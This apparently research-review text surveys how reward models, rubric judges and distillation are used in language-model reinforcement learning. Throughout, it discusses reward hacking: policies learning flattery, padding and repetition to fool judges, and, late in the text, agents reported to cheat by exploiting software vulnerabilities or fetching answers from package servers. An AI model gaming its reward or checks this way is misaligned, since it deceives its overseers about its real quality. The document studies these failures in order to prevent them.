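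Giving a judge access to a tool isn't enough alone. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen judge a Python interpreter, and its average score on three tests of judging changed from 83.9 to 83.6. When they also gave it a procedure for deciding which criteria and tools to use, the score rose to 86.2. A policy trained with this judge as the reward for instruction-following averaged 45.9 on three benchmarks, against 44.7 for the closest comparable method.

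Some developers instead use tools to write the rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model search for facts and common mistakes before it drafts the criteria. This could fill some of the gaps that a judge can't. Their rubrics include criteria that forbid specific false claims, though these only cover mistakes that someone anticipated.

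### How much exposure is safe?

In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the medical policy trained with the weak judge made five passes through 12,519 prompts in about 475 steps, or roughly 130 prompts a step. At that rate, its HealthBench score peaked after about 26,000 judged prompts. With the strong judge, the score peaked after about 46,000 and had barely fallen by the end of the run. Both runs used the same rubrics, policy and training settings, so the better judge is the most likely reason for the later peak, although there was only one run with each judge.

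Even the weaker judge's figure of 26,000 is about four times the 6,400 judged prompts estimated for R1. That doesn't make it a safe limit for other runs, because the medical policy was much smaller than R1 and learned a single domain. The comparison with R1 also can't show that rubrics are safer than scalar reward models. Gunjal and colleagues, too, compared rubrics with overall scores from the same generative judge, so their results don't settle that question.

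As an alternative to a fixed step limit, Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score in each run, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

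A developer can use that signal to detect when a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric, but not when the rubric has stopped describing a good answer. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end, although the panel preferred the untrained policy's answers when grading without the rubric. A stronger judge can make longer training against the rubric safe for the qualities the rubric covers. To check other qualities, a developer needs people or models that haven't seen the rubric to compare answers regularly, starting early in the run.

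## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

A frozen reward model, which developers don't update during RL, can become less accurate during a run because the policy moves away from the answers that the reward model was trained on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that it becomes steadily less reliable on the kinds of answer that the policy now writes most often.

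Length bias is an example. Suppose the preference pairs only compare answers of 100 to 300 words, but the policy writes 800-word answers by step 500. A few hundred new comparisons between 300-word and 800-word answers would supply the missing information, but a frozen reward model is never trained on them.

R1's limit of 400 steps ends the run before this gap does much damage. Refreshing instead aims to close the gap by updating the learned reward during the run with answers from the current policy. If it works, long training against a learned reward is dangerous only when that reward is frozen, and a developer could use both verifiable and learned rewards for the whole run, provided the updates keep pace with the policy.

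### The loop and the price of labels

Each round of refreshing has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, a stronger model or a checker labels some of those answers, for instance by choosing the better of two.
3. The developer updates the judge on the new labels, either with a small adjustment or by retraining it on all the labels so far.
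4. The updated judge scores answers, the optimiser updates the policy, and the next round samples from the changed policy.

Labels are usually the expensive part of updating the reward model. Human raters must be paid for every comparison and have to work during the run, so training may have to wait for them. A stronger model answers quickly but needs compute for every label. In Yang and colleagues' work on rubrics, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one used in training. The stronger model's errors also limit how good the updated judge can become. A checker costs very little to run but can only label answers to checkable prompts. Using the judge's own scores as labels costs nothing extra but adds no outside information.

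Updating the judge takes compute too, which is partly why DeepSeek didn't retrain R1's reward models.

### New preferences after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a version of the loop that collects new preferences after every 64 prompts. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the reward model was about the same size. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the human raters. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the simulated rater chose between two of them, and the reward model learned from the 64 choices before it was next used to train the policy.

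That training uses the reward model's estimate of the probability that one answer beats another:

signal for A = P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε

If the probability is 70% and ε is zero, the signal is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. If ε is 0.02, for example, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18, so training raises the probability of good answers slightly more strongly than it lowers that of bad ones. Earlier online methods, which had no ε, improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small ε prevented the collapse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also prevented it, but produced worse policies.

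The most efficient version also selected which pairs of answers the rater compared. One hundred small networks on top of the reward model each estimated how likely one answer was to beat the other, and the rater compared the pair for which those estimates varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the estimates varied most for "positive" and "Neutral." and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would give the reward model almost no new information.

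With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched a policy trained the usual way on 200,000. In the usual method, all the labelled answers come from the starting policy and the reward model then stays frozen. Asghari and colleagues also project that matching this version at one million choices would take the usual method a thousand times as many, but they extrapolated that figure from the curves. Retraining both models from scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, also beat the frozen reward model, so updates can help even when they don't follow every batch.

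This is strong evidence that labels on current answers are more useful than labels on old ones, though the best version also benefited from choosing its questions. It is weaker evidence about exploitation. The simulated rater graded the final policies, so a policy that had only learned to fool the smaller reward model would have scored badly. But the same rater had supplied the labels, so the experiment would not have detected answers that fooled the rater itself. The experiment also used preferences for every prompt, including mathematics and coding, so it doesn't test refreshing the reward model alongside a checker.

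### A critic corrected by checkable tasks

A mixed run already produces fresh labels, because the checker scores the current policy's answers at every step. Moonshot AI used such labels in training Kimi K2, an open model it described in a 2025 technical report. For open-ended prompts, K2 writes several answers and then acts as its own critic, comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot updated this critic during the same RL run, using rollouts from checkable prompts and the checker's scores for them.

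Suppose the policy writes two solutions to an equation, one right and one wrong but persuasive, and the critic ranks the wrong one higher. The checker's verdict reveals the mistake, and the next update can correct it. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over, so that learning to reject persuasive wrong solutions also makes the critic better at judging essays. That is plausible for errors of logic and fact. But a checker's verdicts contain no information about whether a poem is padded or a reply is flattering, so they can't correct how the critic judges those qualities.

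Moonshot therefore added fixed rules against some known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The company warns that these rules may favour confident answers even where doubt is appropriate. It reports no comparison with a frozen critic, so how much the updates contribute is unknown.

The closest published test is *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which one model searches for information to answer questions and also acts as its own critic, writing advice mid-search. The critic learns to prefer advice from searches that ended in a right answer over advice from searches that failed. Training only the searching or only the advice eventually stopped improving performance, while alternating between the two kept raising it. The full method averaged 52.5% exact matches on seven benchmarks, against 49.7% for GRPO from the same starting model.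 However, the critic produces advice rather than a reward, so the policy has little to gain by exploiting the critic's errors.

K2's design gives a reason for mixing that is separate from forgetting. If the last stage of a staged run contains only open-ended prompts, the checker has nothing to score, so the critic gets no corrections when the policy depends on it most.

### One model as policy and judge

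Kimi K2's critic and policy come from the same model. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains both roles in a single GRPO loop. Each batch contains three kinds of prompt. For mathematics and coding problems, a checker scores the model's answers. For preference prompts, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward depends on how well the resulting ranking matches the labelled one. For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers and then scores them itself, and those scores become the rewards.

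The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ:

reward = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the labelled order is A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a reward of 1/3. Training leaves out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge before it relies on its own scores.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures of prompts. Their main baseline used a separate, frozen generative judge. GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval responses, and RewardBench measured how accurately each trained model judged.

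| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate frozen judge | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 |
| Joint, all three kinds of prompt | 44.8 | 35.7 | Not given |
| Joint, no open-ended prompts | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| Joint, no checkable prompts | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| Joint, no preference prompts | Not given | Not given | 62.4 |

The joint policy did better than the baseline on both kinds of task. The researchers emphasise the gain on AIME, from 12.1% to 16.5%, but that is fewer than three additional problems out of 60. On Qwen3-8B, the joint method again beat the baseline on AlpacaEval, by 2.5 points, while the mathematics averages were almost equal.

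Lu and colleagues cite a RewardBench score of 85.2 as evidence that the model becomes a better judge than a dedicated one. That score comes from a mixture in which the model never scored its own answers, and which produced a poor AlpacaEval result. Still, the model reached 84.7 on RewardBench when it both scored its own answers and trained on preferences, so self-scoring doesn't seem to have damaged its judgment. Its judgment was far worse without preference prompts.

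The preference prompts came from five public datasets, so the answers in them were old and written by other models. The judge's weights change throughout the run, but nobody labels the current policy's answers to open-ended prompts. If the policy discovers a new exploit, the preference data may not cover it. The experiments don't track quality over time, so they can't show whether this happened.

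### A fixed reward model with a changing list of penalties

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for bad habits in the ones that the reward model favours. It can add at most one penalty each time, and only for a habit that appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new rollout against the list:

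reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose the policy acts as a counsellor. One reply scores 1.2 but opens with "Okay" and asks three questions, and a second scores 0.9 and does neither. If both habits are on the penalty list, the first reply's reward drops to 0.2, so the update favours the second. A penalty stays on the list until no sampled rollout triggers it.

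Over 200 steps, the large model reads only 40 × 32 = 1,280 of the 102,400 rollouts, while the smaller model checks them all. The large model also runs in the background, so training doesn't pause for it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on counselling and short stories, using a separate reward model for each. GLM 5.2 graded the results on the benchmarks MindEval (scored 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (scored 0 to 100).

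| Task | Reward during training | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. But two other judges regraded the counselling conversations and found that Dynalize led by at least as much.

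The penalties slowed the decline but did not fully stop it, since both scores slipped between the best checkpoint and step 200. At 32 prompts per step, each run had used 6,400 judged prompts by step 200, the same as the estimate for R1. With the reward model alone, quality had already fallen by then, so the amount of exposure to the reward model that suited R1 was too much here. Unlike R1, these runs had no checkable prompts, and they used different reward models.

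Baldo and colleagues then tested whether retraining the reward model would work as well. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the counselling rollouts. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and no penalties, and the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added the pairs to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model and started a new run. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, this time because of mostly new habits. The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it reflected neither the repair nor the remaining weakness.

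This counts against repairing a reward model once and then freezing it again, but not against refreshing it as the policy trains, because the retrained model got no labels for the policy's new habits as they appeared. The new pairs also reflected penalties written by a language model, and human preferences might have corrected more.

Some evidence from outside language models supports patching a reward instead of relearning it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward for a sequential decision task. They repeatedly compare the behaviour it produces with that of a reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the reward. The training discourages changes where the original reward already ranks behaviour correctly. On a suite of tasks known for exploitable rewards, this took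 far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The approach suits a reward that is mostly right but wrong in a few specific places, which is also what Dynalize assumes about its reward model.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

When a rubric is fixed, a criterion stops affecting training once every rollout meets it, because it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, ByteDance, 2026) has the policy write new criteria for its own reasoning as it trains on mathematics. A separate, frozen model decides whether each rollout meets them.

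A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with answering correctly across the rollouts for that problem. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and a criterion about checking each step holds for three of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. The correlation is 0.5, so the criterion counts. If it held for two of each, the correlation would be zero, and if it held for all eight, the correlation would be undefined. The method drops the criterion in both cases. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that count, which encourages it to replace those that have stopped being useful.

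For the solution, the checker gives 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the rubric adds between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore gets at most 0 and a right answer at least 1, so good marks for reasoning can't make up for a wrong result.

An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 and 48.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 34.8% and 46.6% when trained with the checker alone. A 4-billion-parameter policy gained less and didn't improve on AIME 2024. In a version that didn't reward the policy for useful criteria, the rubric became easier to satisfy during training, while its correlation with right answers stayed flat. With that reward, the correlation rose, the criteria became harder to meet, and the policy reached higher accuracy, though both versions beat the checker alone.

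The correlation test is a weak filter in small groups. If four of eight rollouts are correct, a criterion that four rollouts meet still has a 24% chance of passing even if it has nothing to do with correctness. The method also needs a checker to identify the right answers, so it can't yet create rubrics for poems or advice. Sheng and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Criteria can also become useful again after they seem finished. In its story run, Dynalize dropped a penalty for excessive length and later had to restore it. The method in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes criteria dormant when the failures they describe disappear and reactivates them if the failures come back. Its rubrics guide changes to the software around an agent, such as its tools and memory, while the model's weights stay fixed. On unseen tasks, the method averaged 53.7% with a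 Qwen model, compared with 49.2% for the best alternative.

### When a changing critic failed like a frozen one

A judge can change throughout a run without getting any better. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained agents to complete tasks without breaking rules, such as by repeating a request that someone has just refused. One experiment, on consumer-service tasks, tested three ways of penalising violations: with a fixed program, with the policy itself as a critic that changed with every update, and with a frozen copy of that critic. The 1.7-billion-parameter model failed nearly every attempt at first, so the penalties had to supply most of the training signal.

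| Source of penalties | Violations per episode | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 0.38 | 33% |
| Changing critic | 0.94 | 0% |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 | 0% |

Both critics caught every real violation, but about 6% of the actions they flagged were innocent. Since the changing and frozen critics failed alike, Li and Shi blame these false positives rather than the changes to one critic. This fits the comparison with the program, which produced no false positives. They don't report a more direct test, in which the program would be given the same share of false positives. The program wasn't reliable either. Its success rate averaged 33% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

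Also, nobody labelled the changing critic's mistakes, so nothing corrected it as its weights changed with the policy's. The result is therefore evidence that sharing a model with an improving policy isn't enough to improve a judge. It doesn't test the refreshing loop, in which new labels correct the judge.

False positives complicate refreshing, however. If a critic flags 100 actions and 6 of them are false positives, 94% of its penalties are correct. If the policy then learns to avoid 90% of the real violations while the number of false positives stays the same, the critic flags about 15 actions, and roughly 40% of its penalties are wrong. The critic's precision falls sharply because the policy has improved, and a refreshed critic would have to produce fewer false positives just to stay as precise as before.

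Wang and colleagues tried to improve a reward model using its own scores, without new labels. Their method, SAVE, estimates the average score of the current policy's answers to each prompt. It treats answers that score well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, then trains the reward model to separate the two more clearly. This can make the reward model's existing preferences more consistent, but it can't reveal that a preference is wrong. For example, if the reward model gives long poems higher scores, SAVE will use long poems as its examples of good ones.

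SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average score on six tests from 76.0 to 77.3, while further training on old preference data raised it to 76.4. The policy trained alongside the SAVE reward model won 53.3% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model. A fresh policy trained against the finished SAVE reward model won 54.2%, which suggests that the benefit came from the better reward model and not from updating it while the policy trained.

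### Drift, shifting scales and collapse

The most serious risk of refreshing the judge is that it drifts with the policy. If the policy starts ending its answers with confident self-praise, and the labeller rates those answers higher, each update trains the judge to reward self-praise more. This can happen as easily with labels from a stronger model as with the judge's own scores, and after a few rounds the judge may no longer apply its original standard.

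A developer can guard against drift by testing every new version of the judge before using it. Chen and colleagues check software changes in a similar way, accepting a change only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. For a judge, the set would consist of answers labelled by people. It would need to include recent exploits, because the retrained reward model in the Dynalize experiment would have passed a test on its old kind of data.

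Rewards from different versions of the judge also aren't comparable. An answer that scores 7 at step 100 might score 5 at step 500 because the judge has become stricter. GRPO still works as long as one version scores the whole group, since it only compares answers within the group. But the reward curve no longer shows progress. In the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, the rubric reward fell while accuracy rose, because the criteria had become harder. Exploitation is also harder to detect. Its usual sign is that the training reward rises while quality falls elsewhere, but changes in the judge now move the training reward too. Rescoring a fixed set of answers with each new version would separate changes in the judge from changes in the policy.

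In a mixed run, a shift in scale can also change the balance between the two kinds of reward. Suppose four poems get scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7, and the updated judge gives them 1, 5, 5 and 9. If the optimiser doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the best poem's advantage doubles from 2 to 4, while a right answer in mathematics gets the same advantage as before. The judge's influence therefore doubles, even though the developer hasn't changed the weighting of the two rewards.

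Instability is harder to predict because each model's training data depend on the other model. One example is the collapse that Asghari and colleagues prevented with a small constant. In SAVE, a seemingly harmless simplification, replacing the learned estimate of the average score with each group's actual average, lowered the reward model's test average from 76.0 to about 69.

Updating the judge less often gives a developer time to test each version before it affects the policy. The periodic method that Asghari and colleagues tested also restarts both models from their original weights in each round, so an error in one round's weights doesn't pass directly to the next. But each refresh then requires a complete new training run for both models.

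## Reward model first, or separate training followed by distillation

A developer can keep the two kinds of reward apart without leaving the reward model until last. They can train with the reward model first and use checkers in the later stages, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade in 2025. They can also train a separate model on each kind of reward and then distil them all into one, as DeepSeek did for V4 in 2026. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses parts of both methods.

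### RLHF as the first stage

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in five successive RL stages: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. In an early study, they had put mathematics and programming before RLHF. They reversed the order because their fine-tuned models produced rambling, repetitive output, which RLHF reduced. Shorter reasoning is more likely to reach an answer within the length limit, so the mathematics stage started from a stronger model and needed fewer steps. They do not report scores for the earlier order.

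Part of the shortening comes from how they computed the reward. The reward model normally reads only the final answer. If the policy hits the limit of about 12,000 tokens while still reasoning, the reward model gets the unfinished reasoning instead. Its training data contained no examples like this, so it usually gives a low score, and the policy learns to finish sooner.

The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

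| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

RLHF raised the programming score by 10.5 points even though its prompts included no programming. LiveCodeBench scores code by running it, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found a large loss in mathematics after training on chat alone, but their policy didn't write long reasoning that RLHF could tidy up.

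The ArenaHard column is relevant to the durability argument for R1's schedule, which is that long training on checkable tasks may erode what users like. Over the next three stages, which used only rule-based rewards, the model lost 2.3 of the 20.1 points it had gained, although the instruction-following stage alone took about 3,000 steps. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to the policy training on its own answers in RL. It keeps producing its old habits, and those habits survive if they also earn reward in the new stage, as concise answers often do. But a bad habit that no checker penalises would survive for the same reason. Because a language model grades ArenaHard, the stable score can't show whether the policy kept good habits or exploits.

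Instruction following was the one clear conflict. RLHF cut the IFEval score by 20.7 points, because people often prefer answers that break a strict constraint. The checker for constraints had the opposite fault, since it gives full marks to a bad summary as long as it stays under 300 words. For models that always reason before answering, the researchers therefore brought the reward model back in the second stage as a gated bonus:

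reward = 1 + σ(reward model's score, normalised within the group) if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0

An answer that meets the constraints earns 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above the group's average and 1.27 if it scores one below. So these models were trained on both kinds of reward in their second stage. The model in the table is the only one that used its reward model in just the first stage.

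### What made 800 steps possible

The RLHF stage lasted about 800 steps of 128 prompts, with no KL penalty:

800 steps × 128 prompts = 102,400 judged prompts

That is 16 times the 6,400 estimated for R1, and twice as many updates. The researchers took several precautions to make such a long stage workable. The most important was probably using a reward model with 72 billion parameters, five to nine times as many as the policies had.

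They also drew all RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because on prompts unlike those it was trained on, its scores became misleading and training often turned unstable or collapsed. They removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts too, because leaving mathematics in had lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2% in early experiments. This is a small effect on a small benchmark, but it is consistent with the evidence that reward models sometimes prefer wrong solutions.

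A weaker reward model shows how much depended on these choices. With one of 7 billion parameters, an earlier 7-billion-parameter policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Its ArenaHard score dropped sharply once the benchmark corrected for style. The researchers stabilised these runs with a KL penalty, a different way of averaging the loss over tokens, and a cap on extreme rewards:

| Method, each with a KL penalty | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-corrected |
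| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with capped rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Capping the rewards allowed 400 more steps. Those steps raised the plain score by 2.1 points but lowered the corrected score by 0.8, so a stable run can still involve exploitation.

### Why Nemotron-Cascade 2 changed the order

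*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved instruction following to the front and RLHF to the middle. Its model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The model trains first on instruction following, then jointly on science questions, tool use and structured output. Distillation comes next, followed by RLHF, and training ends with long documents, programming and software engineering.

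They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves, which better fine-tuning data had changed. The initial checkpoint was already strong enough in mathematics to serve as the mathematics teacher during distillation, so there was less need for RLHF to prepare it for reasoning. Training on constraints still damaged the qualities people prefer, but RLHF no longer did much harm to instruction following, so it made sense to do RLHF second to repair the damage.

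The first Nemotron-Cascade paper had predicted that a large generative reward model might resolve this conflict, and the new model used one with 235 billion parameters. However, the new RLHF stage also had a KL penalty and lasted only about 30 steps, or 3,840 judged prompts. Either change could explain why it did less harm. Together, the two papers support the practical rule of putting a stage that damages another skill before the stage that can restore it, but they don't show that reward models belong first or last.

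### How on-policy distillation works

The distillation stage in Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses three teachers, all from the same fine-tuned model. The mathematics teacher is that model itself. The second is the model after RLHF, and the third is the model after instruction-following training and the joint stage. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain.

The student writes an answer, and the teacher then computes how probable each token was, given everything the student had written before it. Every token gets its own advantage:

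advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives the word "so" a probability of 0.8 at some point and "but" 0.2, while the teacher gives each 0.5. If the student writes "so", the advantage is log(0.5 / 0.8) = −0.47, and training makes the word less likely there. If it writes "but", the advantage is log(0.5 / 0.2) = +0.92. The average over the student's own choices is

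0.8 × (−0.47) + 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ −0.19

The average advantage is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, usually called the reverse KL. Raising the average advantage to zero therefore makes the two distributions equal.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas distillation can correct a single bad word in a good answer. Distillation also doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so it still works when every answer is right. Because all teachers supply log probabilities, developers don't have to put a checker's and a judge's scores on one scale.

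Yang, Liu and colleagues compared distillation with RLHF from the same starting checkpoint, on the two parts of ArenaHard v2:

| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation used about a third as many steps as the longer RLHF run (52 versus 160), matched it on creative writing and beat it by 4.8 points on hard prompts. The difference in the number of answers sampled may be larger. At each step, distillation sampled 4 answers to each of 128 prompts, while the model's main RLHF stage sampled 16 per prompt. If the compared runs used the same settings, distillation sampled about 27,000 answers and RLHF about 328,000.

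But the 52 steps don't include training the teacher with RLHF, so reaching these scores took more compute in total than the distillation alone. The comparison shows that a model can quickly acquire learned preferences from another model that already has them, but not that distillation can replace training against a judge.

### DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5

DeepSeek had merged its RL stages for V3.2, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation then replaced that mixed stage entirely. DeepSeek fine-tunes a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and trains it by GRPO on rewards for that domain alone. More than ten teachers then train one student, with a weight w for each:

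loss = w₁ × KL(student from teacher 1) + w₂ × KL(student from teacher 2) + …

*DeepSeek-V4* justifies distillation as a way to avoid the performance loss that often occurs when developers merge models' weights or use mixed RL. This reverses DeepSeek's earlier position, which credited V3.2's merged stage with preventing forgetting. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't support the new claim with a test of both methods on the same model, so it is evidence of what DeepSeek now prefers but only weak evidence that mixing was worse.

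DeepSeek also changed how it computes the loss, comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. In the example with "so" and "but", the true average is −0.19, but any one sampled word gives −0.47 or +0.92, and this noise can make training unstable. Using the whole vocabulary takes more computation but gives the exact divergence at each position.

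For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. As in Kimi K2, the policy acts as a generative judge with rubrics, and RL trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this requires few human labels and calls the scoring highly robust, but reports no measurement of how much the policy exploits it.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses distillation to repair a staged run. The model goes through RL on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general tasks such as writing, role-play and translation. The general stage combines rules, outcome reward models and generative judges. According to Zhipu, the outcome models are efficient but easier to exploit than the generative judges, which are noisier. Zhipu also adds answers by human experts, because training only on model-written answers tends to produce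 verbose, formulaic prose.

Each training stage can weaken skills learned in the one before. To recover them, a last stage uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers for a student model, with prompts from each teacher's training set. The student writes one answer per prompt, in batches of 1,024. The order of the RL stages then matters less, because a checkpoint from before a skill was lost can restore it.

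In *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes training specialists in parallel and then distilling them as the emerging recipe in industry, and he doesn't think the field has accepted Nemotron-Cascade's sequential method as state of the art. DeepSeek has kept to its recipe, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a last stage with more than 40 teachers, some with a different architecture from the student.

### Does the student inherit the teacher's exploits?

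Separate training prevents a judge's errors from affecting the mathematics specialist. If the writing specialist starts to exploit its judge, the developer can retrain that one model or go back to an earlier checkpoint. During distillation, the student trains on no judged prompts, so its exposure to the judge is zero by the count used for R1.

That count is misleading, because the student learns to match whatever the teacher does. Suppose a teacher was trained with a judge that gives higher scores to answers that open with "Great question", and it now starts 60% of its answers with "Great", compared with the student's 10%. Whenever the student writes that word first, the word's advantage is log(0.6 / 0.1) = +1.79, the same as it would be for a useful habit with those probabilities.

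How quickly an exploit passes to the student should depend on how often the student already produces it. Training acts on the student's own answers, so common habits such as flattery and padding get many positive updates. A bizarre exploit, such as the invented usage policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues found, would get almost none if the student never began writing it.

Experiments on other traits make inheritance plausible. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), small students learned from teachers that had received further training after the ordinary recipe. The students improved about as much when trained only on problems the teacher got wrong as on problems it got right. Distillation from a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student was ineffective, even on problems that teacher had solved. The students therefore seem to pick up a way of writing and reasoning, which need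 not come with correct answers. This evidence is indirect, since the teachers weren't known to exploit a judge.

Distillation also makes the teacher's probabilities a new target for exploitation. The teacher scores each token given what the student has already written. If the student repeats a sentence many times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to another repetition, so the two models agree and the loss is low even though the answer is useless. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) measured this effect by inserting repetitions into a student's text, and sixteen of them cut the divergence 63-fold.

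*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two pairings of teacher and student. In one, the teacher gave higher advantages to correct and shorter answers, and the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. In the other, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, favoured overlong and repetitive answers among those the student wrote. The student learned this preference and collapsed into such answers without learning to reason like the teacher, so a teacher's scores can cause harm even if its own answers don't have these flaws.

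*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accordingly recommends choosing a teacher whose signal separates the student's right answers from its wrong ones, because the strongest teacher isn't always the best. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) also use a checker to decide when to trust the teacher. This scored 2.9 points higher than ordinary distillation on reasoning and coding, with answers of up to about 1,000 tokens. Both methods require known right answers, so they offer little protection against a writing teacher that flatters its judge.

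Teachers trained only with checkers need inspection too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently tried to cheat during RL, sometimes by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or getting answers from package servers. DeepSeek blocks these attempts by restricting file and network access. A developer with 40 teachers has to check each one for such habits before distillation.

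### What distillation fails to pass on

In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked whether a student keeps its other abilities when it learns from specialists. They used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of three mathematics datasets, then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On benchmarks close to the training problems, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B.

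The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those problems, so the students may have inherited much of the loss. To test this, the researchers switched the teacher to Qwen3-32B, which is better than the student at most of these problems, but the student still ended 3.0 points below its starting score. A flawed teacher therefore explains only part of the loss, and the narrow range of prompts seems to explain the rest. When the researchers replaced 10% of the simple school problems with problems from a broader collection, the student beat its starting model on all five benchmarks.

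They also compared distillation from several teachers with mixed RL on the same combinations of mathematics data. Mixed RL lost 15.7 points on the harder problems and distillation lost 11.2, which gives some support to DeepSeek's choice. But the researchers did not tune the mixture for either method. All the tasks also had checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence about combining a checker with a judge of writing.

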